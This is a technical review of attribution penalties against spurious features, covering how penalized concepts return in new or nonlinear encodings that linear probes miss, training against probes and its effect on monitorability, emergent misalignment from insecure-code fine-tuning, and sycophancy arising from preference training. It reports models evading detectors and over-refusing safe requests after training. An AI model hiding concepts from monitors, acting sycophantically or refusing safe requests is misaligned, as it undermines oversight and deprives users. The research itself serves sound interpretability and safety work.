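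Partial confounding causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) point out in *BiasFlow* that a group's average activations depend on its mix of classes. If 95% of the water images and 5% of the land images show waterbirds, the difference of means contains 90% of the average difference between the two kinds of bird, even if the network doesn't encode the background.

Deng and colleagues avoid this by comparing averages within each class. They add the squared distance between the averages with and without the spurious feature to the training loss. This penalizes how strongly the network encodes the feature rather than how strongly its readout relies on it. Their experiment on recognizing blond hair in celebrity portraits, with gender as the spurious feature, shows that the two can differ. A network trained with GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, but a probe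 could still read gender from its activations 92.5% of the time.

When they then froze this network and trained a new readout on the biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%. With their penalty added to GroupDRO, the new readout reached 64.1%, and the probe's accuracy was 72.2%. A penalty on encoding can therefore give some protection if someone later trains a new readout on confounded data, whereas a penalty on reliance constrains only the readout used during training. But comparing averages within a class requires examples of that class both with and without the spurious feature, and in a perfectly confounded training set each class has only one kind.

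### How much the 64 pairs explain

In the Waterbirds experiment, the missing examples come from the 64 pairs. Each pair includes a bird on the wrong background, so the method has 64 counterexamples, about 3% of the number of training images. The pairs have no class labels, but they separate the two features because the background changes while the bird stays the same.

For a linear readout, a designer could compute an equivalent of the gradient penalty directly from the pairs, without using an attribution. If δ is the average difference between the water and land activations, changing the background changes the score by ⟨w, δ⟩ on average, which equals c times the length of δ. Penalizing c² is therefore the same, apart from scale, as penalizing the square of the average change in score between two pictures of the same bird.

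Fel and colleagues compared the penalties with erasure methods, which remove the concept from the activations. The simplest subtracts the concept coordinate, replacing z with z − av. When the encoder was frozen, this method and two more elaborate ones reached about the same accuracy as the penalties. The main advantage of the penalties was that the background remained easy to detect along the original direction, which is useful for monitoring it. Most of the improvement in the frozen network therefore seems to come from having the right direction rather than from the particular way of penalizing it.

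The penalty had a larger effect when training updated the whole network. At block 9, networks trained with the penalties were more accurate than those treated with the erasure methods. Dreyer and colleagues also found erasure less dependable. They changed each test image's activations so that the concept coordinate matched the average for images without the shortcut. With VGG-16, this worked about as well as their penalty on the brightened X-rays and the photographs with timestamps. With another network, it cut accuracy on normal skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%, while the penalty cut it to 78.7%.

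A more demanding test would compare the penalties with a method that trains directly on the same 128 images. The designer could label the 64 birds and add the images to the training set as ordinary counterexamples, which might work as well here as the moved coins did in CoinRun. Without labels, training could penalize any difference between the network's scores for the two images in a pair. A concept direction might still have an advantage, because it is learned from the 64 pairs but applied to all 2,066 training images. Comparing the penalties with erasure cannot measure that advantage, since both depend on knowing how the background is represented in the activations.

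Such clean pairs are also hard to find outside a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. A patient usually has no second X-ray that differs only in the presence of a chest drain, and Fel and colleagues estimated the drain direction from annotations on 600 X-rays balanced for disease and drains. A balanced set like this includes counterexamples with known diagnoses, so a designer who has one could train the model on it directly.

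The case for a concept penalty is stronger when examples of the concept are easy to find but counterexamples for the task are not. Fel and colleagues estimate a direction for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give in to its user, from conversations outside the training data. For Waterbirds, a designer might use photographs of lakes and forests without birds, although the direction estimated from them could differ from the one in which the background moves the activations when a bird is in front.

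## How a penalized concept returns during training

A penalty on a fixed concept direction can stop measuring the concept if the layers below it keep training. The penalty limits how much the output responds to changes along that direction, but the task loss still falls when information about the concept reaches the output some other way. Gradient descent can then lower both the task loss and the penalty by encoding the concept along a new direction, where the penalty doesn't apply. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention rather than the more common "obfuscation" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, whereas gradient descent only changes the weights to reduce the loss.

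### A two-layer linear model

Fel and colleagues analyze a model with a core feature x and a spurious feature s. Its encoder W and readout w are both linear, so activations z produce the output ⟨w, z⟩. Once the model has learned to use s, they remove the part of z along the direction encoding s and keep removing it as training continues. The output becomes ⟨w, Pz⟩, where P is the removal. This acts like an infinitely strong penalty, because nothing along the removed direction can affect the output.

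Let δ be the prediction error, meaning the output minus the target. Let Wₛ be the part of the encoder that carries s, so that s contributes s · Wₛ to the activations. With squared error, gradient descent changes Wₛ at the rate

−(average of δ · s) · Pw

where Pw is the part of the readout that survives the removal. Pw has no component along the removed direction, so the old encoding of s stays exactly as it was. A new encoding grows along Pw, which is the direction the readout already uses for the core feature. The growth starts at once, even if the removal was perfect, because the formula doesn't depend on how much of s remains. It depends on the error, which now contains s because the prediction has lost its s term.

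For example, suppose z₁ = x, z₂ = s and the target is x + s. A readout with weights (1, 1) outputs the target exactly. Removing z₂ leaves an output of x, so the error δ is −s. If x and s are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of δ · s is −1. Pw is (1, 0), so a training step of size 0.1 changes z₁ from x to x + 0.1s. Further steps bring the output back to x + s, while z₂ still equals s but has no effect on the output.

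In this example, s carries information about the target that x lacks, so the model needs s to regain its accuracy. Under perfect confounding, it doesn't. If s always equals x, the model can make up for the removal by strengthening its response to either feature, and gradient descent does some of both:

| Stage | Output if x and s are independent | Output if s always equals x |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | x + s | x + s |
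| Just after the removal | x | x |
| After further training with small steps | x + s | 1.65x + 0.35s |

In the confounded case, the model stops rebuilding its reliance on s after regaining about a third of it, because the error is then zero. The repair is therefore only partial. If s later became −x, the model would output 1.3x, whereas a model that had learned to use only the core feature would output 2x.

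Fel and colleagues also solve the cases in between. When x and s are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the model first recovers most of its accuracy by using both features, then slowly shifts weight from x back to s. With a correlation of 0.95, and if the model relearns both features equally fast, its reliance on s has returned to 53% of its original level by the time it has recovered 98% of the loss that the removal caused. Training to convergence restores the other 47%. Stopping early can therefore preserve about half of the benefit, but only if the core feature can largely replace the spurious one.

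The same thing happens in deeper networks whose layers each add their output to a running total, as in most modern models. Training pushes every layer below the removal to rebuild the concept in the same way, so freezing only the nearest layer would not prevent its return. Freezing all of those layers would, and Dreyer and colleagues did this with their concept penalty. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* predicts a similar failure when developers remove a concept's direction from the gradient instead of the activations. If the concept helps the model fit the training data, the model will eventually express it some other way.

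### What happened to the background on Waterbirds

When Fel and colleagues trained the whole DINOv2 network on the perfectly confounded Waterbirds images, information about the background moved, disappeared from the penalized layer, or remained in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

When the penalty stayed on the original direction, worst-group accuracy improved, but the difference of means between water and land images turned steadily away from its starting direction. Without a penalty, the direction barely changed. The linear model predicts this, and a new linear probe can still find a concept that has moved in this way.

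The background disappeared when the researchers kept updating the direction and penalized gradient × input at the last layer. Training can lower this attribution by shrinking the readout's slope, so that the readout uses the background less, or the concept coordinate, so that the encoder represents the background less. The encoder's representation changed here, as the average activations for images of the same kind of bird on land and water backgrounds merged. These averages stayed apart under the plain gradient penalty, which doesn't include the coordinate.

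Fel and colleagues could control this outcome by weakening the training signal that passes through the coordinate. The background stayed as readable as in ordinary training when the signal was below a critical level, but the original direction abruptly stopped detecting it above that level. By blocking the signal completely, a designer can therefore reduce reliance on a concept and still monitor it.

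The background did not always disappear completely. In one set of runs, the AUC of newly trained probes on DINOv2 fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. In a ResNet-50 trained with the same penalty, the background stayed linearly readable. Removing the background from a layer helps behavior because the readout can't use what the layer doesn't encode, but it also makes it harder to check what the network has recognized.

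The hidden form appeared when an erasure method called LEACE was applied at block 9, in the middle of the network. LEACE makes the average activations for land and water images equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Afterward, the AUC was 0.44 for the original direction and 0.59 for a new linear probe, but above 0.98 for a nonlinear probe. Linear probes worked again within two layers, so the later layers had made the information linearly readable again.

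A single ReLU unit shows how this is possible. Suppose x and s are each either −1 or 1. Then

max(0, x + s) = ½(1 + x + s + xs)

Linear erasure removes the s term but leaves the product xs. If x and s are independent, the product averages zero whether s is −1 or 1, so a linear probe cannot use it to detect s. A later layer that also receives x can recover s, because multiplying xs by x gives s. A ReLU layer that receives both features already computes something like this product, so training only has to strengthen it and adapt the later layers to decode it.

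The attribution penalties did not have this effect at block 9, where the original direction still detected the background with an AUC of at least 0.98. The hidden encoding on Waterbirds is therefore direct evidence about erasure but only indirect evidence about penalties on reliance.

### Re-estimating the direction

In their main Waterbirds runs, Fel and colleagues re-estimated the background direction every 100 steps so that the penalty could follow it as it changed. They also compared intervals of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, using the gradient × input penalty at the last layer and ten random starts.

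With updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. Each update sharply reduced how strongly the model encoded the background and how much its output responded to it. With longer intervals between updates, both grew back, and accuracy dropped more after the next update before recovering.

The right interval between updates depends on how fast the network rebuilds the concept. Rebuilding is faster when the learning rate is higher and when the penalty blocks a larger reduction in task loss. Each update removes what the network has rebuilt, which raises the task loss and causes the network to start rebuilding again. Rebuilding slows as the network learns to do the task with the core feature. A designer can monitor rebuilding between updates by measuring the attribution along the current direction, which requires examples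 of the concept but no task labels.

Updating the removed direction often has its own risk, which Fel and colleagues demonstrate in a small network with one ReLU block below the removal and one above it. The network's inputs are six core features and one spurious feature, all independent. At regular intervals, they re-estimated the spurious feature's direction and removed it from the activations. They measured the network's accuracy immediately after a fresh removal. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the spurious feature and 65.2% without it. In the table, R² is the share of the spurious feature's variation that a probe could predict.

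| Measurement | Updates every 20, 50 or 100 steps | Updates every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe | 0.90–0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Accuracy after a fresh removal | About 50% | 80% |

With slow updates, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time. A fresh removal then lowered accuracy to chance, even though the core features alone should have allowed higher accuracy. As in the two-layer model, the rebuilt feature shared its direction with the core features, so the removal damaged them too. A similar overlap developed on Waterbirds when the researchers re-estimated LEACE at every step. The cosine similarity between the background and bird directions rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50.

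With fast updates, a linear probe detected almost nothing, yet the network still used the spurious feature as well as before. It had learned to rely on a product like xs, which a nonlinear probe could decode almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). A designer who checked only the linear probe would have concluded that the removal had worked. The accuracy test showed that it hadn't, because a network that had lost the spurious feature could not have exceeded 65.2%.

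No update interval is clearly safe. The results in the table come from a single random start. In a second experiment with five random starts, networks updated every 20 steps at first rebuilt the concept linearly, but after 600 to 800 steps all of them had switched to the nonlinear encoding. The product grows slowly because it is of little use until a later layer can decode it, and that layer has little to learn from until the product is strong. A short test can therefore end before the switch happens.

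When the researchers took out the block above the removal, the output was linear, so it could not depend on the product. But the repeated removals then also erased the core features, until accuracy fell to chance.

These toy networks were under more pressure to keep the spurious feature than a network trained on perfectly confounded data would be, because they could not reach full accuracy without it. The experiments show that frequent re-estimation can lead a network to encode a concept nonlinearly, but they do not show how often this would happen with an attribution penalty.

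### The dispute over training on internal measurements

If training changes how a network encodes a concept, it can also make the probes used to inspect the network unreliable. For this reason, some critics oppose any use of internal measurements in training. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyze that method. They need that technique to detect misbehavior, and he expects training on it to make the model's thinking harder to read. On this view, an internal measurement, like a held-out test set, is valuable because training has not optimized against it.

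Goodfire, which develops methods for training on a model's internals, suggests using different tools for training and testing instead. Developers would train with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and reserve more thorough ones for testing, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. Testing can use more compute because it happens less often. The company describes this as a hypothetical solution that would itself need extensive testing. It also acknowledges that many current tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent the test can be.

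Goodfire also argues that training methods can avoid much of the problem by not working against gradient descent. The two-layer model somewhat supports this. It regained all of its reliance on the spurious feature when the target required that feature, but only about a third when the core feature was enough. A penalty should therefore work better when the model has another good way to do the task.

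The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda sees the benefits and risks as questions for further research. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, agree and test one of the more worrying cases, continually updating a probe while training against it. Training against a fixed probe may make only that probe unreliable, so a replacement could still work. Continual updates push the model to evade linear probes in general, as in the toy network, and might leave no replacement that works.

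### Experiments with continuously updated probes

Libon and colleagues trained language models to be less harmful or more honest, using a probe as the only signal of what to change. At each step, the model wrote answers and the probe scored its activations for signs of harmfulness or dishonesty. Training then pushed those activations toward the harmless or honest side of the probe's boundary. A second term in the loss kept the model's behavior on ordinary requests close to the original. The researchers either left the probe fixed or trained it further after each step, using the current model's activations on the same labeled examples.

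This method discourages activations that express a concept, while an attribution penalty discourages reliance on the concept, but both make an internal measurement part of the loss.

Fixed probes did not change the models' behavior enough. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Continuously updated probes worked much better, lowering the score from about 0.70 to 0.16 for Mistral 7B and 0.19 for a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been disabled when Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment. Both models kept at least 95% of their original performance on general tests.

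Libon and colleagues measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several together, without a loss in general performance.

The models trained against harmfulness often did not give good answers. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often, they treated the request as benign, for example by answering a question about bombs with a harmless recipe, or they wrote disrupted text, which was especially common with Mistral. A probe can discourage an unwanted kind of answer without specifying what the model should write instead. In the honesty experiments, the answers remained coherent and relevant.

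The concepts also remained readable. Libon and colleagues trained new linear probes on the finished models and measured their AUC on held-out examples:

| Model and concept | Before training | After training against a linear probe | After training against 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

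In Fel and colleagues' version of the harmfulness experiment, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training steps, whether or not they updated the probe used for training. New linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 steps on Mistral, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, but new linear probes could still tell them apart.

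Nonlinear probes improved on the new linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in models trained without a harmfulness penalty. The concept had apparently moved without taking on the nonlinear form found in the toy network. Each setting used only one random start, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so these results don't rule out a nonlinear encoding in longer training or larger models.

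The damage to the original probe depended largely on how training used its score. In the experiments above, the gradient passed through the score and directly changed the activations used to compute it. Fel and colleagues also used the score as a reward, which made low-scoring answers more likely without sending a gradient from the score to those activations. The original probe then kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. Goodfire reports a similar result for hallucinations. The company calculated the reward on a frozen copy of the model, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

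A model can still behave badly when the concept remains readable. When Fel and colleagues continued training with a harmfulness reward from a frozen copy, the original probe still worked after 400 steps on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. But the models responded to harmful requests with long moralizing or repeated refusals, and answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests, respectively. Earlier studies reviewed by Libon and colleagues also found that training against a detector can lead a model to evade the detector instead of behaving better.

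Training a new probe requires labeled examples of the behavior, which the researchers had for harmfulness and dishonesty. Someone checking a model for a problem nobody has identified yet would not have such examples. They would depend more on existing tools, so it would matter more whether those tools still worked after training.

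## Finding the features to penalize

An attribution penalty covers only the features the designer lists, so training can shift the model's reliance to an unlisted shortcut. Suppose the earlier two-feature model has a third input. The core feature is x, the listed spurious feature is 3x, and an unlisted copy of the spurious feature is also 3x. Gradient descent starts from zero, and the loss penalizes the square of the listed feature's weight.

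The penalty eventually pushes the listed feature's weight to zero, and the copy gets the weight that the spurious feature had in the unpenalized two-feature model. Training ends at (0.1, 0, 0.3), with the copy supplying 90% of the prediction. Without the penalty, the two spurious features would have equal weights, and training would end at (1/19, 3/19, 3/19). The table shows each model's output if a spurious feature later reverses its sign.

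| What reverses | No penalty | Penalty on the listed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Only the listed feature | 0.05x | x |
| Only the unlisted copy | 0.05x | −0.8x |
| Both | −0.89x | −0.8x |

A designer who tests only the listed feature would see perfect results. But the penalty makes the model worse when only the copy reverses, because without the penalty the two spurious features would cancel out and the core feature would decide the sign.

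### Fixing one shortcut at a time

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out when this happens. The paper's method edits the training images instead of penalizing attributions, for example by giving each image a random background so that the background no longer predicts the label. In a linear model with noise-free data, this gives the same weights as in the example above, up to scale.

The model is predicted to be right when a simple total is positive. Each feature's strength is the square of its size, so the core feature has strength 1 and each spurious feature has strength 9. The total is the core feature's strength, plus the strengths of the untreated shortcuts that agree with the label, minus the strengths of those that disagree. When only the copy disagrees with the label, treating the listed feature changes the total from 1 + 9 − 9 = 1 to 1 − 9 = −8, because the listed feature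 agreed with the label and no longer counts.

When both mislead, the total rises from −17 to −8. In this model, treating another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The list can be incomplete, because the model gets every group right once the core feature is stronger than all the untreated shortcuts combined.

Li and colleagues documented the effect in image classifiers in 2023 and compared it to the game Whac-a-Mole. Alavi reproduced it on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomizing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing the watermark instead reduced accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomizing both raised worst-group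 accuracy to 98.2%.

The losses were much larger on photographs of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. After Alavi randomized four of the shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other four pointed to the wrong label.

These experiments removed the treated shortcuts almost completely. When Alavi edited only half the training examples in a simulation of the linear model, the model still relied somewhat on the treated shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. A weak attribution penalty would probably also shift reliance less.

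Listing every feature that might be spurious is also risky, because the list could include a core feature. If the designer of the two-feature model penalized the core feature by mistake, training would end at (0, ⅓), with the model relying entirely on the shortcut. The equivalent mistake for Alavi is an edit that changes the bird but keeps the old label. When only the background was randomized, making this mistake in 5% of the edits cut worst-group accuracy on the two-shortcut Waterbirds from 93.4% to 63.4%.

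### Searching attribution maps

Training data alone is not enough to distinguish perfectly confounded features. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a related result for data from several environments, such as different hospitals. If nobody records which environment each example came from, a method cannot learn the features that stay reliable across environments without further assumptions or information. A method for finding shortcuts therefore needs some outside knowledge.

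A person who looks at attribution maps can supply such knowledge, but only if the maps show the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew to look at images that contained it. They helped little when the researchers looked only at images without the tag, as someone who didn't suspect it might. Maps of networks that did not rely on the tag often highlighted it too, much as happened with the watermark in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

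Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a shortcut that participants had not been told about, the median rating was 4 for those who saw only its predictions and 3 for those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those using a concept-based method rejected it, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, concludes that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

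One problem with inspecting single images is that a map may not show a shortcut even when the model uses it consistently, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out. Some methods therefore combine the maps from a whole dataset. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use three models to test whether a classifier relies on an attribute such as a patient's sex:

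- the classifier under test;
- a model trained to predict the attribute;
- a reference model trained on the original task, with data balanced by the attribute.

Their method, OSCAR, divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by attribution in each image, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then measures the correlation between the classifier's ranking and the attribute model's, after removing what the reference model's ranking explains. When the attribute almost always matched the label in training, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 on celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. It generally fell as Achara and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data. A probe was much less informative. On the portraits, it predicted gender almost as well from the reference model's activations as from the confounded classifier's (AUC 0.97 against 0.98).

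At test time, Achara and colleagues also reduced the weight of the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut. This raised one network's worst-group accuracy on the portraits from 20.8% to 74.8%, but the same architecture improved only from 25.9% to 30.3% on chest X-rays, where signs of a patient's sex may be spread over the whole image.

OSCAR requires labels for the attribute, roughly aligned images and a balanced training set, but not masks. It can therefore test a suspected shortcut but cannot find new ones. A designer with a balanced training set could also just use the reference model. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) extends the approach to separate several shortcut patterns, but still relies on the same three kinds of model.

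### Asking a language model

Fel and colleagues used a language model to decide which features were spurious. Their classifier had to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. A linear readout trained on these images, using a frozen medical image encoder, reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 56.0% when trained on balanced data.

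They identified the features to penalize in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated training images with and without a collapsed lung.
2. They showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training images that activated each feature most, with the active areas highlighted. The model rated from 0 to 10 how clearly the feature marked something spurious.
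3. They used the features rated 8 or higher to score a pool of 600 X-rays. Within each diagnosis, the 40% with the highest scores served as examples of the shortcut and the 40% with the lowest scores as examples without it.
4. They paired these images and computed the average difference between their activations. To this direction they added others along which the differences varied most, since drains can appear on either side and at different angles.

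They then penalized the readout's reliance on all of these directions, using the same kind of penalty as on Waterbirds. One prompt told the language model about the drains and asked it to look for tubes. The other didn't mention drains and asked for anything that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, but the language model still found the drains, along with electrodes, printed text and image borders. With either prompt, some of the penalties matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

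Their margin over it means little, because the test set had only 25 patients per group and a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The penalties based on the language model's ratings also did better than those based on drain annotations, but this comparison favored the language model because its version could use several directions and the annotated version could use only one. Fel and colleagues found that using eight directions also helped with annotated pairs.

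The language model replaced only some of the annotation. The researchers still needed the diagnoses, and they used drain labels to balance the pool of 600 images. They also used worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, grouped by diagnosis and drain, to choose every setting, including the number of directions. Someone who did not suspect the drains could not have assembled this pool or validation set, even if they had written the second prompt.

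Alavi instead compares images that the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with images that it classifies correctly and confidently. Language models describe how the two sets differ and propose possible shortcuts. The method then tests each proposed shortcut by editing it in images and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. This procedure identified the background as a shortcut in Waterbirds and gender as one in the celebrity portraits.

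A test for shortcuts should measure changes in the score rather than count changed answers. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog photographs, changing one rarely changed the answer because the others outweighed it. A test based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight.

The benchmarks in these tests contained some counterexamples, and a classifier's mistakes on those are the most informative. Under perfect confounding there are no counterexamples, so a classifier may make few mistakes on the available data. A variant that looks for low confidence and disagreement between two networks might still work in that case, but Alavi tested it only on data with counterexamples.

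### Finding the shortcut in the weight update

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for finding the shortcut in the changes that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower dataset, makes to a model's weights. Its main example is emergent misalignment, in which language models fine-tuned to write insecure code can also become misaligned on unrelated questions. A language model wrote the code examples under instructions to hide the vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would, so the examples all teach a malicious persona along with the coding task.

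Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small update, ΔW, for each of many weight matrices.
2. For each ΔW, compute the top singular vectors, u and v. The update's strongest effect is to detect the pattern v in a layer's input and add the pattern u to its output.
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune the original model again. At every step, remove the part of the gradient that would strengthen this link between v and u.

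GRASP prevents the model from learning a new dependence on the persona, rather than penalizing that dependence, and leaves the original model's knowledge of the persona in place.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that u and v approximate the persona's true directions, u_S and v_S, under three assumptions. They treat each example's gradient as the sum of a persona part and a task part.

- The persona part has the same direction in every example and differs only in size, which averages a.
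- The average task part has size m and is spread about evenly over r directions. Individual examples also vary independently around this average, by an amount of typical size τ or less.
- The persona part is large: a is much greater than both m and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

The theorem then states that

|u · u_S| × |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − O(τ/(a√N))

where 1 would be a perfect match. For example, if m is half of a and the task covers 25 directions, the middle term is 0.2. The last term shrinks as the dataset grows. The persona stands out because it pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the persona part is large because the original model does not expect ordinary coding tasks to come with malicious intent, so it has more to learn.

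The two-feature model shows why the task has to be varied. All its gradients point along (1, 3), which is close to the spurious feature's direction, (0, 1). GRASP would find the shortcut fairly accurately, but blocking the direction it finds would stop the model from learning anything.

GRASP also produces a direction when the assumptions are false. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting it and checking that the first singular value, which measures the strength of the top direction, is well above the second. In two of their experiments, it was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as large. If the second value reflects the strongest direction of the task, these ratios make the theorem's lower bound only about 0.13 and 0.29, even without the last term. A gap also shows only that one direction dominates, which could be the task itself. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on its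 experimental results:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behavior | Ordinary | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

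The first model had 32 billion parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion. The first two datasets were meant to train the model to write vulnerable code and to give subtly bad medical advice, so their task scores measure how well it learned to do that. In the political experiment, the original model's probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The GRASP-trained model's financial advice scored higher than the ordinarily fine-tuned model's, but well below the original model's 1.69.

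In the coding experiment, the researchers also tried blocking a direction they had estimated from answers labeled as aligned or misaligned. After one pass through the data, 0.6% of answers were misaligned, but this rose to 3.3% after two. They attribute the increase to the model encoding the persona along new directions, which is the kind of failure Goodfire predicted. With GRASP, no answers were misaligned after two or three passes.

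None of these experiments used the discovered direction in an attribution penalty. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed the direction from the activations during the medical fine-tuning, which left 1.3% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.5% for GRASP.

The GRASP researchers chose datasets that plausibly met their assumptions and knew in advance which unwanted behavior to measure. Without that knowledge, a developer could still run GRASP but would have trouble telling whether it had removed a shortcut or part of the task.

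## Whether the method scales to language models

The insecure-code examples all carried the same malicious persona, but a language model can also learn an unwanted habit from data in which hardly any examples show it. A designer can't draw a mask around such a habit, and there may be no obviously bad examples to delete. Fel and colleagues tested an attribution penalty on one such habit, sycophancy, in models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

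### Preference training

The sycophancy arose in preference training, in which each example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response y to a prompt x as

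r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that it gave before DPO, and β is a constant. A response has a positive reward if DPO has made it more likely. The preference margin, m, is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

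where σ is the sigmoid. This loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 0.13 when m is 2, so training widens the margin. It can do so using any feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. If the chosen responses tend to be longer or more agreeable, the model can lower its loss by favoring length or agreement.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly. After each answer, a user message challenged it, for example by telling the model it was wrong and should acknowledge the mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 versions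 of the challenge. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

The DPO data contained almost nothing that resembled these conversations. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples. None of those 11 showed a model giving up a correct answer.

Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model generally writes better responses, but it is also 22.5 times as sycophantic. DPO on these pairs makes the student more like the larger model and less like the smaller one, including in situations that the data don't cover. The labels were reasonable, but they perfectly confounded quality with the other differences between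 the two models.

Swapping the labels supports this explanation. Training on this half of the data gave a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the chosen and rejected responses reversed. In 15 further runs with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Contrasting the two responses also mattered, since training the model only to imitate the chosen responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast the two responses raised it at least as much as DPO.

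Developers could therefore reduce the problem by using different models to write the responses. The other main part of the OLMo data drew its responses from 23 models and used GPT-4.1 to compare them. Training on that part alone produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did. But more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so choosing less sycophantic models could mean accepting worse responses.

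### Penalizing the preference margin

Fel and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs written by the two Qwen models. When they used a language model to look for sycophancy in the data, it flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs, and more rejected responses than chosen ones, so they had to find the sycophancy direction using other text.

In their most fully documented run, they used 4,706 conversations in which the model, before DPO, answered a question correctly and was then challenged. It gave in 2,217 times and kept its answer 2,489 times. The direction is the difference between the average activations of these two groups at layer 17 of 32.

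They then ran DPO with a gradient × input penalty on how much the preference margin relied on this direction. The penalty discourages the model from preferring a response because of whatever the direction represents. Training took 975 steps, and they re-estimated the direction every 10 steps.

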